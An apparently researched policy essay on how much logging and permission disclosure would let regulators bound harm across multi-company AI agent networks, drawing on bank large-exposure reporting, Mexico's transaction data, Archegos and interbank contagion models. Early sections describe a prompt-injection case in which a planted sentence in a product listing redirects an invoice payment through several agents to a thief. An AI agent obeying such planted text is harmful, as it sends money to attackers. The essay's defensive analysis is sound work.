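# How much logging AI developers would have to disclose to bound harm across agent networks: the bank-reporting analogy

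## What would it mean to bound the harm an agent network could do?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on outside systems, for example by sending a message, editing a record, placing an order or moving money. Many companies now run agents, and one company's agents increasingly deal with another's. Bank regulators have long faced a similar situation, because banks lend to one another and no outsider sees all the loans. Regulators have ways to work out from partial reports how far one bank's failure could spread. Something similar might work for agents if companies disclosed enough for an outsider to set an upper limit on the damage, but it is hard to say how much disclosure that would take.

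Suppose a manufacturer buys parts through a purchasing agent. The agent asks a supplier's sales agent for a quote, receives an invoice and passes it to a payment agent, which sends the money. A different company runs each agent. Somebody then slips a sentence into a product listing that the sales agent reads, saying that payment for the item should go to a new account. The sales agent copies the sentence into the invoice, the purchasing agent forwards it, and the payment agent sends the money to a thief. Each company's records, viewed alone, look fairly ordinary.

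In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. The attack works because the agent takes in its user's instructions and the text it finds as one stream, and *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) explains that it has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), agents also tend to trust messages from other agents and pass them on unfiltered, so a planted instruction can travel through ordinary business traffic.

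The set-up is realistic. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examines a system built on Google's protocol for agent payments, with separate agents for shopping, selling, processing the payment and holding the customer's credentials. Cryptographic authorisations protect the payment, but not the reasoning that leads to it. *GreyZone* (2026) tried something close to the invoice trick on a banking assistant, using a note meant to divert a vendor's payment to someone named Alice. In one run the assistant selected Alice as the payee, but it then asked the user for confirmation, as its standing instructions required, and no money moved. For now a person usually takes that last step, but Breeden (2026) noted in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, that technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate it.

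### Who runs what, and who sees what

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model in a loop that plans a step, acts with the tools available and observes the result. An agent network is any set of agents that can pass messages, data or tasks to one another, whoever runs them. The three agents in the example form a network, although nobody designed it as a whole.

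The developer is the organisation that builds the underlying model, and the deployer is the one that runs an agent or puts it to use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which deploys OpenAI's systems in its own products but did not develop GPT-4. The parts purchase therefore involves three deployers and one to three developers.

A deployer can often see little more than its own agent's inputs and outputs. It may not know which other agents its agent called, as Srinivasan (2026) points out in a discussion of legal liability. Accident reports have the same limitation. Nugteren observes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that each provider can report only what is in its own logs, so the interaction that caused the harm may not appear in any report. Reid and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as agents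 move out of a single organisation, first into shared marketplaces with agreed rules and then onto the open internet, which has no central authority. Some failures there are outside any single organisation's control.

### What a regulator can rule out without seeing everything

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, not just one member of it. In banking, the classic route is a chain of unpaid loans, in which one bank fails, its lenders lose money, and some of them fail too.

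Suppose banks A and B have each borrowed 10 billion euros from three banks, C, D and E. The regulator knows how much each lender has lent in total and how much capital it has, but not who lent to whom. A bank fails if its losses exceed its capital. Then A collapses and repays nothing.

| Lender | Total lent (bn) | Capital (bn) | Lent to A if each lender splits evenly | Lent to A in the worst case |
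|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The regulator can be sure that C and D are safe without seeing any loan contracts. Even if D lent everything to A, D's capital would cover the loss. Only E is in doubt. It loses 3 billion and survives if it split its lending evenly between A and B, but it loses 6 billion and fails if it lent everything to A.

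Both patterns of lending fit the reported totals, and so do many others. A network is compatible if it matches everything the regulator has on file. The worst-case bound is the greatest harm in any compatible network. In this example, it is one further failure.

The regulator can now tighten that bound with very little extra information. It needs to know whether A owes E more than 5 billion, and it can find out by requiring banks to name any borrower that owes them more than that amount. If E names nobody, E survives in every network still compatible with what the regulator knows. If E names A, the danger is real and the regulator knows where it is. Either way, the regulator neither has nor needs a full map of the loans.

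### Record, estimate and bound

Three easily confused questions about a network require different evidence: what happened, what will probably happen, and what could happen at worst.

A log records an agent's past inputs, outputs, tool calls and messages. With the logs of all three companies, an investigator could follow the planted sentence from the product listing to the thief's account. But a clean log is weak evidence of safety. The *GreyZone* run ended without a payment, and an investigator could not tell from its log what the same assistant would have done in a bank that had left out the confirmation step.

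An estimate is a judgment of what is likely under some assumptions. The even split in the banking example is an estimate, and a reassuring one, because no other bank fails. *Reconstruction of Financial Networks for Robust Estimation of Systemic Risk* (Mastromatteo, Zarinelli and Marsili, 2011) found that, in simulated banking systems, assuming loans are spread as evenly as the reports allow severely understates contagion.

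Estimates for agents already exist too. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, model a fleet of agents as a random network. Each agent has *c* links on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability *q*. An outbreak stays small if the product β = *cq* is below 1, but above 1 it can spread to a fraction *S* of the fleet, where *S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*). At β = 2 that is about 80% of all agents, and dividing the fleet into 16 sealed groups cuts it to about 5%, provided the compromise starts in one place. These figures describe a typical network of an assumed kind. Nagaraj and Lee say they chose the numbers for illustration, and they leave open how to measure the real ones.

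Bounding the harm an agent network could do requires knowing what is possible, not how likely it is. A permission record is often more useful for this than a log, because it states what an agent can do and whom it can contact, whether or not it has ever done so. However, the bound may be far above any harm that is likely to occur, and a regulator who acted on every alarming bound would forbid a lot of harmless activity.

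A bound also depends on how complete the list of connections between agents is. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a firm can seal off its agents' shared tools and credentials and still leave them free to write to one another. An agent that cannot hack another agent may still persuade it to do something. A bound that counted only the technical links would then be too low, which is worse than having no bound, because people would rely on it.

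### Following harm through an agent network

Harm can spread between agents through text, whereas between banks it spreads as losses. A reachable path is a chain of possible connections from a point where harm can start to an action that causes it. In the example, the path runs from the product listing, through the sales agent and the purchasing agent, to the outgoing payment.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a workable test for whether two agents connect. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel counts every message channel as two-way, even when one agent seems only to give orders, because the reply can carry an instruction back. The full method then keeps only the links whose potential impact passes a threshold that the company sets. A path between two agents shows only that one could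 in principle influence the other, not that it did.

Parisel's method is for a single enterprise, where a security team can look up what each agent may do. Nobody can do that across three companies, so the regulator has to consider every network compatible with what the companies report. If the supplier reports nothing, the regulator has to allow that the sales agent may read pages anyone on the internet can edit, which makes the number of possible starting points enormous.

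The regulator may still be able to put a firm limit on the harm. Suppose the payment company reports that its agent needs a person's approval to send more than 5,000 euros a day to accounts it has not paid before. Then a thief with a new account can take at most 5,000 euros a day from that agent without fooling a person, however complicated the network upstream is. Bank D's losses were limited in the same way, because it could never lose more than it had lent. The limit holds only if ordinary software outside the model enforces it. In the *GreyZone* test, the confirmation rule was part of the assistant's written instructions, and a model may follow a planted note instead of those instructions.

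Harm can also reach many agents without spreading between them. If the three companies use the same model, one cleverly worded sentence may fool all three agents separately. Economists call this a common exposure, meaning that many parties depend on the same thing and so fail together. SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a policy note, lists it alongside interconnectedness among the main sources of systemic financial risk. Adding more agents does not dilute this risk. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's illustrations, a shared fault occurs 3% of the time. The expected harm per agent is 0.18 units, but the average in the worst 5% of cases is about 0.75, regardless of fleet size. A regulator with a perfect map of which agents can contact which others would miss this risk unless the map also showed which model each agent runs on.

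### The proposal and where it comes from

The proposal is to ask companies for the least information that makes the worst case either tolerable or visible. The worst case is tolerable if even the most harmful network compatible with what companies disclose does no more harm than the regulator is prepared to accept. It is visible if the harm could be greater but the regulator can see which agent or connection is responsible and ask about it next. This is preferable to requiring complete logs because logs are full of customers' private business, and Chan and colleagues warn that detailed ones cost more to keep and take more expertise to analyse.

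The idea comes from banking. Mastromatteo and colleagues built an algorithm that generates networks compatible with partial reports, and suggested in their abstract that it could help "control the amount of information regulators need to require from banks". They had in mind the threshold above which a bank must disclose a loan. Lowering that threshold leaves fewer networks compatible with the reports. They demonstrated this on invented networks because their attempts to get real data from central banks had failed.

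Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that combined agent logs could help researchers model how a malfunction spreads through a network of agents. They did not build such a model or ask how few logs it would need.

No one appears to have worked out the full proposal for agents. Nagaraj and Lee come closest, but they start from assumed parameters rather than company disclosures, and they note that no existing process for managing model risk measures who may address whom. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) works through scenarios of how interacting agents could go wrong, which helps in deciding what to look for but doesn't limit the damage. A proposal in AI Frontiers would have agents register a profile with a third party, which could keep sensitive details in escrow unless an agent caused harm. These profiles would help a business decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar agent. They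 would also give a regulator some of the information needed to bound the harm, though that isn't their purpose.

Much of the other material needed to bound the harm does not exist yet. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) finds no published standard for stating what a deployed agent may do, and adds that the teams running agents do not always fully measure the agents' reach. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) finds that no supervisory text prescribes a format for agents' records. Supervision is unusually thorough in finance, but even there, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the tools for protecting the system as a whole deal with human failure and not with failures that arise between agents.

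Nagaraj and Lee also question whether disclosure would help much. They argue that monitoring and later detection do nothing about irreversible harm. A leaked customer file, for example, can't be recalled the way a bank may recover a misdirected payment. For such harm they see only structural remedies, such as removing the dangerous ability from the agent or reducing how many agents depend on one model. The argument seems right, but it is a stronger objection to logs than to permission records, because a regulator can read a permission record before anything goes wrong and see which ability would have to be removed.

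## What do banks report, and what do regulators still not see?

The regulator in the earlier example knew how much each bank had lent in total and could order banks to name their biggest borrowers. Real regulators receive both kinds of information. An aggregate report gives a bank's total lending to and borrowing from all other banks, without naming them. A bank's exposure to another bank is the amount it would lose if that bank failed to pay. A large-exposure report lists every exposure above a set threshold and names the counterparty.

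### The main reports

Banks compile aggregate reports from their ordinary accounts. Every licensed bank sends its supervisor a balance sheet, usually each quarter, showing its capital, its loans to other banks and its borrowing from them.

Regulators learn the names of a bank's counterparties mainly from large-exposure reports. The international standard for these reports is the Basel Committee's *Large exposures*. Bank supervisors from the main financial centres agreed the standard, and each country writes it into its own law. A bank must report every exposure of at least 10% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits and is the first to absorb losses. It must also report its 20 largest exposures, whatever their size. Its exposure to any one counterparty may not exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, and it must tell its supervisor immediately if it breaches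 that limit.

A stricter limit of 15% applies to exposures between global systemically important banks, the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, publishes the list of these banks every year, most recently on 25 November 2026. Under the Basel Committee's *Large exposure rules for global systemically important banks*, a bank that joins the list has 12 months to meet the 15% limit.

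A bank with 40 billion euros of Tier 1 capital must name every counterparty that could cost it 4 billion or more, and it may not risk more than 10 billion on any of them. If the bank and its counterparty are both on the FSB's list, the ceiling is 6 billion. Most smaller exposures go unnamed, but the regulator knows that no unnamed exposure is larger than the twentieth on the bank's list. If the twentieth is 700 million, no unnamed counterparty can cost the bank more than that, at least as the standard measures losses.

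The limits on exposures matter as much as the reports. If each exposure is capped at 25% of a bank's Tier 1 capital, at least four counterparties would have to fail together and repay nothing to use up that capital. With a 15% cap, it would take seven. Bank E in the earlier example had capital of 5 billion, so its limit would have been 1.25 billion, and it would have broken the law if it had lent 6 billion to bank A. Regulators therefore forbid some of the most dangerous networks of loans as well as observing the network that exists. The main exception is lending to governments, which banks only have to report when it reaches 10% of Tier 1 capital.

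The standard also stops banks from splitting one risk into several small ones. A bank must treat two borrowers as a single counterparty if they would probably fail together. This applies when one company controls the other or earns at least half its income from it. It can also apply to two companies that have no dealings with each other, if both get most of their funding from the same source and could not replace it. A similar rule for AI would count all the agents that run on one model as a single agent for some purposes. The EU already makes financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, which would be a starting point for such a rule.

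National rules fill in the details. The EU's *Instructions for Reporting Large Exposures and Concentration Risk* (2016) provide for reports on the individual bank and its whole group, which must include large exposures exempt from the limit. The US Federal Reserve collects a quarterly report on single counterparties from the largest American banks and from foreign banks with big American operations. The world's largest banks also file yearly data that supervisors use to draw up the FSB's list. These data cover each bank's size, cross-border business and total dealings with other financial firms, but they do not name those firms.

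Trade repositories are databases of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or a currency. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments agreed that firms should report privately negotiated derivatives to these databases. The reports cover individual contracts and identify both parties, so they are the closest thing in finance to a log.

| Report | Who files | How often | What it contains | What it leaves out |
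|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | Every licensed bank | Usually quarterly | Total lending to and borrowing from other banks | All names |
| Large exposures | Internationally active banks | Set nationally, often quarterly | Names and amounts from 10% of Tier 1 capital, plus the 20 largest | Most smaller exposures |
| Systemic importance data | The world's largest banks | Yearly | Size and total dealings with financial firms | All names |
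| US single-counterparty report | Largest US banks, some foreign banks | Quarterly | Names and amounts for the largest counterparties | Smaller counterparties |
| Trade repository | One or both parties to a derivative | Within a day or two of the trade | Both parties and the terms | Ordinary loans, and trades reported only abroad |

### Why regulators can demand these reports

A loan is a contract with two parties, an amount and a repayment date, and the lender has to track all of them to get its money back. A regulator who asks for a list of loans is mostly asking for records the bank already has.

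Each loan also appears in two sets of books, as an asset for the lender and a debt for the borrower. If bank C reports that it lent 5 billion to bank A, and A reports that it borrowed 3 billion from C, at least one of them is wrong and the regulator knows which two banks to investigate. Auditors check both sets of books. And because a bank needs a licence to operate, a supervisor can threaten to revoke it if the bank refuses to report or lies.

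Matching the two reports is hard because a large banking group may own hundreds of companies with similar names. The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for a single legal entity, is meant to solve this. Authorities introduced it after 2008, when they had struggled to work out who was exposed to which parts of Lehman Brothers. But it only helps if firms use it. FSB (2025), a workplan on missing data about financial firms other than banks, notes that analysts may have to exclude some trade-repository records because the identifiers are missing.

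Unlike a loan between banks, a message from a sales agent to a purchasing agent is usually not a contract, nobody has to record it, and the companies behind the agents generally don't need a licence to run them. But each message has a sender and a receiver, so if both companies kept logs and used the same identifier for each agent, an outsider could compare the two records as a bank regulator compares two sets of books.

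### Mexico's daily record

Mexico collects much more than the international standards require. After the country's financial crisis of 1994–95, its central bank, Banco de México, built a reporting system based on individual transactions. *The Money Market Information Model of Banco de México*, by central bank staff Gaytán González and Guzmán Robles, describes the part that covers short-term borrowing and securities trading. Since 1998, banks and brokerage houses have reported all their trades in this market every day, including the price, amount and counterparty. When both parties to a trade have to report, the central bank compares their reports. It also checks them against other filings, such as balance sheets.

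Mexican banks also report every funding transaction daily, in pesos and in foreign currency. According to *The multi-layer network nature of systemic risk* (2015), the central bank can use these reports to compute the exact daily unsecured exposures between banks, and those involving brokerage houses, mutual funds and pension funds. Regulators therefore know the actual network of these loans and do not have to infer it.

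Manuel S. V. and colleagues (2019) report in a paper for the International Statistical Institute's world congress that the central bank's system also covers derivatives, with data collected on each trade since 1999. The central bank later added a single catalogue of counterparties, with their tax numbers, legal entity identifiers and relevant relationships to the reporting firm.

Such complete data would be hard to get without two legal arrangements. The first concerns repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back. Apart from the central bank, the only Mexican financial institutions that may borrow this way are banks and brokerage houses, which all have to report. A pension fund can lend this way without filing anything, because the borrower's report covers the loan. The second is an agreement from 2000 under which the central bank, the finance ministry,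 the bank supervisor and other authorities share data. Manuel S. V. and colleagues explain that it was partly meant to reduce the reporting burden.

Gaytán González and Guzmán Robles cite an analysis of Mexican repos between 2005 and 2016, in which only about 3% of the possible connections were in use for most of the period. An estimate that spread each bank's lending evenly would have put a loan on every possible connection.

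Even this system lacks accurate information on foreign holders of Mexican securities. The transaction data are also highly confidential, and officials may use them only for regulation, supervision and financial stability. Mexico had the further advantage of a short list of members, with 47 commercial banks in 2017, whereas nobody has a similar list for AI agents.

### Archegos: eight banks and one client

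Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a firm that invests one family's wealth. The TRADE's *The collapse of Archegos Capital Management* puts its size at $10 billion and names eight banks that served as its prime brokers, lending to it and trading for it. Archegos's founder, Bill Hwang, made very large bets on a few companies, including the media group ViacomCBS.

Archegos placed these bets through total return swaps. Reuters' *In Archegos fire sale, Credit Suisse, Nomura burned by slow exit* explains that a bank buys and holds the shares, while the client gains or loses as the price moves. The client puts up only part of the value as collateral. Other investors see that a bank owns some shares but don't see the client behind it.

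Each prime broker knew what it held for Archegos but not what the other seven held. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a client with $10 billion takes a $10 billion position at each of six banks. Each bank sees only a position no larger than the client's wealth. If the shares fall by 20%, the client owes each bank $2 billion, which looks easily affordable. But the client owes $12 billion in total and cannot pay.

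The real collapse came in March 2021, when ViacomCBS sold new shares, its share price fell, and the prime brokers demanded more collateral. Archegos could not provide it, and the banks began a fire sale of about $20 billion of stock. Several banks held the same shares, so the early sellers pushed down the price for everyone else. Goldman Sachs was among the first to cut its position and held full collateral against its loans, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in National Mortgage News' *Credit Suisse, Nomura slump as banks tally Archegos damage*. Credit Suisse and Nomura were slower to sell.

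| Prime broker | Loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | About $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | About $2.9 billion, of which $2.3 billion by the end of March 2021 |
| Morgan Stanley | $911 million |
| UBS | About $861 million |
| MUFG | About $300 million, on an early estimate |
| Goldman Sachs | Probably immaterial |
| Deutsche Bank | None |
| Wells Fargo | None |

The figures for Credit Suisse, Nomura and UBS come from BNN Bloomberg's *Nomura, UBS take global banks' Archegos hit to over US$10B*, and those for Morgan Stanley come from Fortune's *Here's how much big banks have lost so far* (2021). MUFG's securities arm announced its estimate in March 2021 without naming the client, and Wells Fargo said it had lost nothing.

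None of the standard reports was well suited to catching this. The banks' public filings gave totals for equity swaps, the type of contract involved. Risk.net pointed out in *What good are risk disclosures anyway?* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had the largest portfolios among American banks. These totals would have pointed to Goldman, which lost almost nothing, and gave little idea of how much any bank had at stake with clients like Archegos.

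Large-exposure reports name clients, but they can make a huge bet look modest, because the Basel Committee measures a swap by a formula for what the client might owe in a default, not by the full value of the shares. Each bank also reports to its own supervisor, and these eight banks came from four countries. A supervisor could have checked that its own bank was within the limit without learning that seven others had the same client. American regulators could not turn to a trade repository either, because the US requirement to report swaps on single shares only took effect in November 2021.

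The other possible source was Archegos itself. As a family office, it was exempt from most disclosure requirements, so the banks' knowledge of its total position depended on what it told them and how well they checked. BTW Media reports that a jury later convicted Hwang and a colleague, Patrick Halligan, and that they received prison sentences of 18 and eight years. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) uses the case to explain why supervisors limit a bank's exposure to one counterparty. The case is a good reason for such limits, but they only cap what each bank can lose, and someone still had to add the banks' positions together to see the danger building up.

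The companies in the parts purchase are in much the same position as the prime brokers, because nobody has the job of combining their records.

### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

Non-bank firms, such as investment funds, insurers and pension funds, held 51% of global financial assets in 2024, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026). Many of them report much less than banks do. In July 2025, more than four years after the family office Archegos collapsed, the FSB wrote that family offices typically still did not have to report their positions.

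Regulators can also miss risks when firms do report. The FSB found that hedge funds mostly report their balance sheets quarterly and in too little detail to reveal crowded trades. In several countries, only the market regulator can see what funds report, and only the bank regulator can see what banks report about lending to those funds. Each regulator therefore sees only one side of a loan, and the law may forbid them to share their data.

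International data collection has been slow. The FSB began collecting monthly data on repos and securities lending in January 2019. By May 2025, only Japan and Mexico were supplying figures for all of these markets, while Australia and Canada were supplying figures only for repos.

The FSB set up a task force to do better. Its fairly narrow test case is borrowing by hedge funds and others to trade government bonds. Bloomberg Government's *Leveraged Bond Trades Need More Scrutiny for Risk, FSB Warns* (2026) reports an FSB estimate that hedge funds have borrowed $3 trillion in cash through repos. Funds often spread this borrowing across several prime brokers, as Archegos did with its swaps.

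The task force missed its mid-2026 deadline to report. In November, Hedgeweek's *Global regulators target hedge fund leverage in sovereign bond markets* said a public consultation was expected within weeks and would probably run into 2027. An FSB spokesperson blamed the delay on poor data and legal limits on collecting and sharing more, according to *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026). Regulators with legal powers and decades of practice have needed this long for one type of trade, so a scheme for AI agents that relies on many countries pooling their records would probably take years too.

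Regulators also lack a full view of private credit, in which non-bank firms lend directly to companies. The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) estimates the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Data from FSB members show about $220 billion in bank credit lines to private credit funds, but commercial data suggest the figure could be more than twice that. So regulators are unsure even of the total for these credit lines, which is the easiest thing to report. *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026) addresses the American totals. National accounts of this kind can show how much a whole sector has lent, but not how much each borrower owes each lender.

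By contrast, American supervisors know a lot about banks' own lending. The FSB notes that the banks in the Federal Reserve's stress tests report every corporate loan facility above $1 million, and that these banks hold over 85% of the US banking sector's assets. Collecting detailed loan data is therefore a largely solved technical problem, but regulators don't have the same power to require that data from other lenders.

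EU rules require private credit funds to report, but the funds list individually only the top five instruments they trade. Many of these instruments have no standard identifier, so analysts often cannot add up what one company owes to several lenders. The rules also cover only direct investments, so if a fund invests in a second fund that made a loan, the first fund's report need not mention the borrower.

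The American car-parts maker First Brands and the American car lender Tricolor were the most prominent of several companies that defaulted in late 2025. The FSB found that in some of these cases, banks had lent to the failed company directly, to private credit funds that had also lent to it, and to other investors with money at stake in it. The creditors were in 11 jurisdictions, and several of the links between them only became fully apparent after the defaults. Markets absorbed the losses without much trouble.

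## How do partial reports narrow the set of possible bank networks?

In a hypothetical system of three banks, A, B and C, each bank has lent a total of 10 billion euros to the other two and borrowed a total of 10 billion from them. The regulator knows only these totals.

If A lent *x* to B, it must have lent the other 10 − *x* to C, and the remaining totals then determine every other loan in the system.

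| Lender | To A | To B | To C | Total lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | *x* | 10 − *x* | 10 |
| B | 10 − *x* | – | *x* | 10 |
| C | *x* | 10 − *x* | – | 10 |
| Total borrowed | 10 | 10 | 10 | |

All the compatible networks therefore belong to one family, and they differ only in *x*, which can be anything from 0 to 10.

Suppose each bank has capital of 6 billion and fails if it loses more than that. If A collapses and repays nothing, B loses 10 − *x* billion and C loses *x* billion. If *x* is 5, both lose 5 billion and survive. If *x* is 10, C loses 10 billion and fails, and B fails next because it had lent everything to C. Whenever *x* is above 6 or below 4, one lender fails straight away, and the other then fails too because it loses all 10 billion it lent.

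With only the totals, the worst-case bound is the failure of the whole system. Suppose banks must name any borrower that owes them more than 6 billion, and nobody names one. Then neither *x* nor 10 − *x* can be above 6, so *x* is between 4 and 6. The regulator can rule out contagion without knowing the exact size of any loan. If the threshold were 8 billion and nobody reported anything, *x* could be anywhere from 2 to 8, and at 7 all three banks fail.

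A report that names another bank is even more informative here. If C reports that A owes it 9 billion, then *x* is 9 and the regulator knows all six loans.

### Counting the unknowns

Economists call this kind of table an exposure matrix. The entry *L*ᵢⱼ is the amount bank *i* has lent to bank *j*. Each row adds up to a bank's total lending, and each column to a bank's total borrowing. The diagonal is empty because banks don't lend to themselves.

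With *n* banks there are *n*(*n* − 1) unknown entries. The totals provide 2*n* equations, but one is redundant because total lending in the system must equal total borrowing. Totals alone therefore do very little to determine a large network, since they leave *n*² − 3*n* + 1 entries free to vary. This is 1 for three banks, 2,351 for 50 banks, and about 3.16 million for the 1,779 German banks discussed below.

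Some questions have the same answer in every compatible network. Bank D in the first example was safe in all of them because it had lent less than its capital. *Strategic Repayment on Graphons* (2026) gives a less obvious example, using a model where banks choose whether to pay their debts early. Whether a complete payment freeze can sustain itself depends on the banks' totals and their own cash needs, not on who owes whom. Individual loans start to matter when some banks pay early and others don't.

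For other questions, the regulator needs more reports. A named exposure fixes one entry of the matrix, whereas a reporting threshold caps the size of all unnamed exposures, which can be millions of entries.

### Why an even spread looks too safe

Regulators who lack data on individual loans usually estimate them by a method called maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the loans are. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the share of all lending that goes from bank *i* to bank *j*, the entropy is −Σ *x*ᵢⱼ ln *x*ᵢⱼ. Of the networks that match the totals, the method picks the one with the highest entropy. The method is appealing because it requires as few assumptions as possible beyond those totals.

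*Systemic Risk, Maximum Entropy and Interbank Contagion* (Andrecut, 2016) sets out the calculation. If banks could lend to themselves, each estimated loan would be total lending multiplied by the lender's share of lending and the borrower's share of borrowing. In the three-bank example, that is a ninth of 30 billion, or 3.33 billion. Setting these self-loans to zero leaves each row adding up to 6.67 billion instead of 10 billion. A standard procedure called RAS then scales the rows to their proper totals, does the same for the columns, and repeats until both fit. Here one round is enough to make every loan between two different banks 5 billion, so *x* is 5.

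The estimate is therefore one of the safe networks, even though all three banks fail for four-fifths of the possible values of *x*. This problem is general because a bank fails when a loss is large compared with its capital, and spreading its lending evenly keeps the loss from any one borrower small.

Real banks don't spread their lending like this, because every borrower needs credit checks and monitoring. *Filling in the Blanks* (Anand, Craig and von Peter, 2014) used data on the actual loans between 1,779 German banks in 2003, worth 855 billion euros. It compared the true network with the maximum-entropy estimate and with a network that matched the same totals using the fewest loans its algorithm could find.

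| | Maximum entropy | True network | Sparsest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible loans that exist | 92.8% | 0.59% | 0.11% |
| Average number of borrowers per bank | 1,649 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Average share of a bank's borrowing from its largest lender | 12% | 85% | 97% |

The maximum-entropy network has 158 times as many loans as the real one. It understated contagion when the three economists simulated bank failures. Andrecut found the same in simulations with 200 banks, where mass failure began at lower loss rates in sparser networks.

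Mistrulli (2011), in *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market*, compared maximum entropy estimates with the actual loans between all Italian banks. According to Ferracci and Cimini (2021), in *Systemic risk in empirical interbank networks*, Mistrulli found that the method typically underestimates contagion but can overestimate it, depending on the network's structure, the banks' capital and how much lenders recover from a failed borrower. So a regulator can't treat a maximum entropy estimate as a reliable lower limit on contagion.

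The euro area, like Mexico, has data detailed enough to make such guesses unnecessary. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026) uses these data to model lending between the area's banks, and adds each bank's capital from the reports it files with supervisors.

### Generating networks that fit the reports

Mastromatteo and colleagues wanted to explore the whole set of compatible networks instead of picking one. They assume that the regulator has three kinds of data:

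- every loan above a threshold θ
- some other loans that the law requires banks to disclose
- each bank's total lending and total borrowing

The number of loans known individually is roughly the number of banks, so most of the matrix is still blank.

The method first considers which loans exist, then how large they are. A pattern of links is compatible if the links can be given amounts that match the totals without any unreported loan exceeding θ. Nobody could check every pattern, because 50 banks have 2²⁴⁵⁰ possible patterns, a number with more than 700 digits.

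The method therefore uses a simpler test, looking for patterns in which every bank has enough borrowers and lenders to account for its totals. For example, if banks must report any loan above 1 billion and a bank has 3.4 billion in unreported loans, it must have at least four borrowers, since three could owe it at most 3 billion. Every compatible pattern passes this test, but so do some incompatible ones, because the banks' requirements can conflict in ways that counting doesn't detect.

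To find such patterns, the algorithm estimates the probability that each possible loan exists. These probabilities depend on one another, since a bank that probably has four borrowers has less need of a fifth. The algorithm therefore recalculates them until they stop changing. It then takes the loan whose probability is closest to 0 or 1 and uses that probability to decide at random whether the loan exists. After updating what each bank still needs, it repeats the process until it has settled every possible loan.

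Running the algorithm many times gives a sample of networks. A separate setting controls how common loans are, and its lowest value gives the sparsest network. Maximum entropy then fills in the loan amounts, which is a weakness of the method.

### The Furfine test

To measure how dangerous each network was, Mastromatteo and colleagues used a stress test named after the economist Craig Furfine. It works as follows:

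1. One bank fails for reasons outside the network.
2. Every bank that lent to it loses a fraction α of the loan.
3. Any bank whose losses now exceed its capital fails too.
4. The newly failed banks cause losses for their own lenders in the same way, and the test stops when a round produces no new failures.

They let each bank in turn be the first to fail, averaged the results, and repeated this for values of α from 0 to 1. In the three-bank example with *x* = 10, C loses 10α billion when A fails, so contagion begins once α exceeds 0.6.

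They ran the test on two kinds of invented network, with amounts measured in units of the reporting threshold.

| | Uniform loans | Unequal loans |
|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that any possible loan exists | 70% | 50% |
| Size of each loan | Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | Mostly around 0.01, with a few much larger |
| Capital of each bank | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Loans known individually | None | None |

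Maximum entropy understated contagion in both cases because it spreads lending evenly, which makes the largest loans too small. In the uniform case, each loan becomes about 0.35, so one bank's failure can cause a typical lender to fail only if α exceeds roughly 86%. In the true network, a bank that has made a loan of 0.9 can fail once α exceeds a third. In the unequal case, an even spread makes the average loan about 0.005, a quarter of the lender's capital. In the true network, about one in nine loans is larger than the lender's capital.

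The estimates improved when the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of loans. But in the uniform case, the estimate of contagion was still too low even when they supplied the correct links, because maximum entropy had again spread the amounts too evenly. Likewise, in the three-bank example, a regulator who learns that all six loans exist has learned almost nothing, since *x* can still be anything between 0 and 10. For agent networks too, a map of which agents can contact each other doesn't show how much damage can pass along each connection.

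These invented networks are also much denser than real ones. They contain at least half of all possible loans, compared with 0.59% in Germany. The results show that the bias exists, but they are not a reliable measure of its size in a real banking system.

### What a lower threshold achieves

Mastromatteo and colleagues then lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.01 for a 30-bank network with unequal loans, in which about 30% of the possible loans were missing.

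Lowering the threshold reduced both the number of compatible link patterns and the greatest share of loans that could be missing, which fell towards the true 30%. One sentence in the paper reverses the second effect, but the limit it gives and the accompanying plot both show the share falling. The share has to fall because a lower threshold rules out networks in which a few huge loans account for all the unreported lending. For example, a bank with 10 billion in unreported loans needs at least two borrowers if the threshold is 5 billion and at least ten if it is 1 billion.

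They suggest choosing a threshold low enough that the sparsest compatible network looks like the true one and few other patterns remain. A regulator can estimate the number of remaining patterns from the reports, but it can't directly compare the sparsest network with the true one, which it has never seen.

### Is the sparsest network the most dangerous?

Mastromatteo and colleagues say in their abstract that their algorithm can produce "maximally fragile structures", meaning the sparsest networks, which give a practical upper bound on contagion. In the body of the paper, they say only that the sparsest network "likely" overestimates contagion. If it always did, a regulator could test that one network and know that the reality was no worse.

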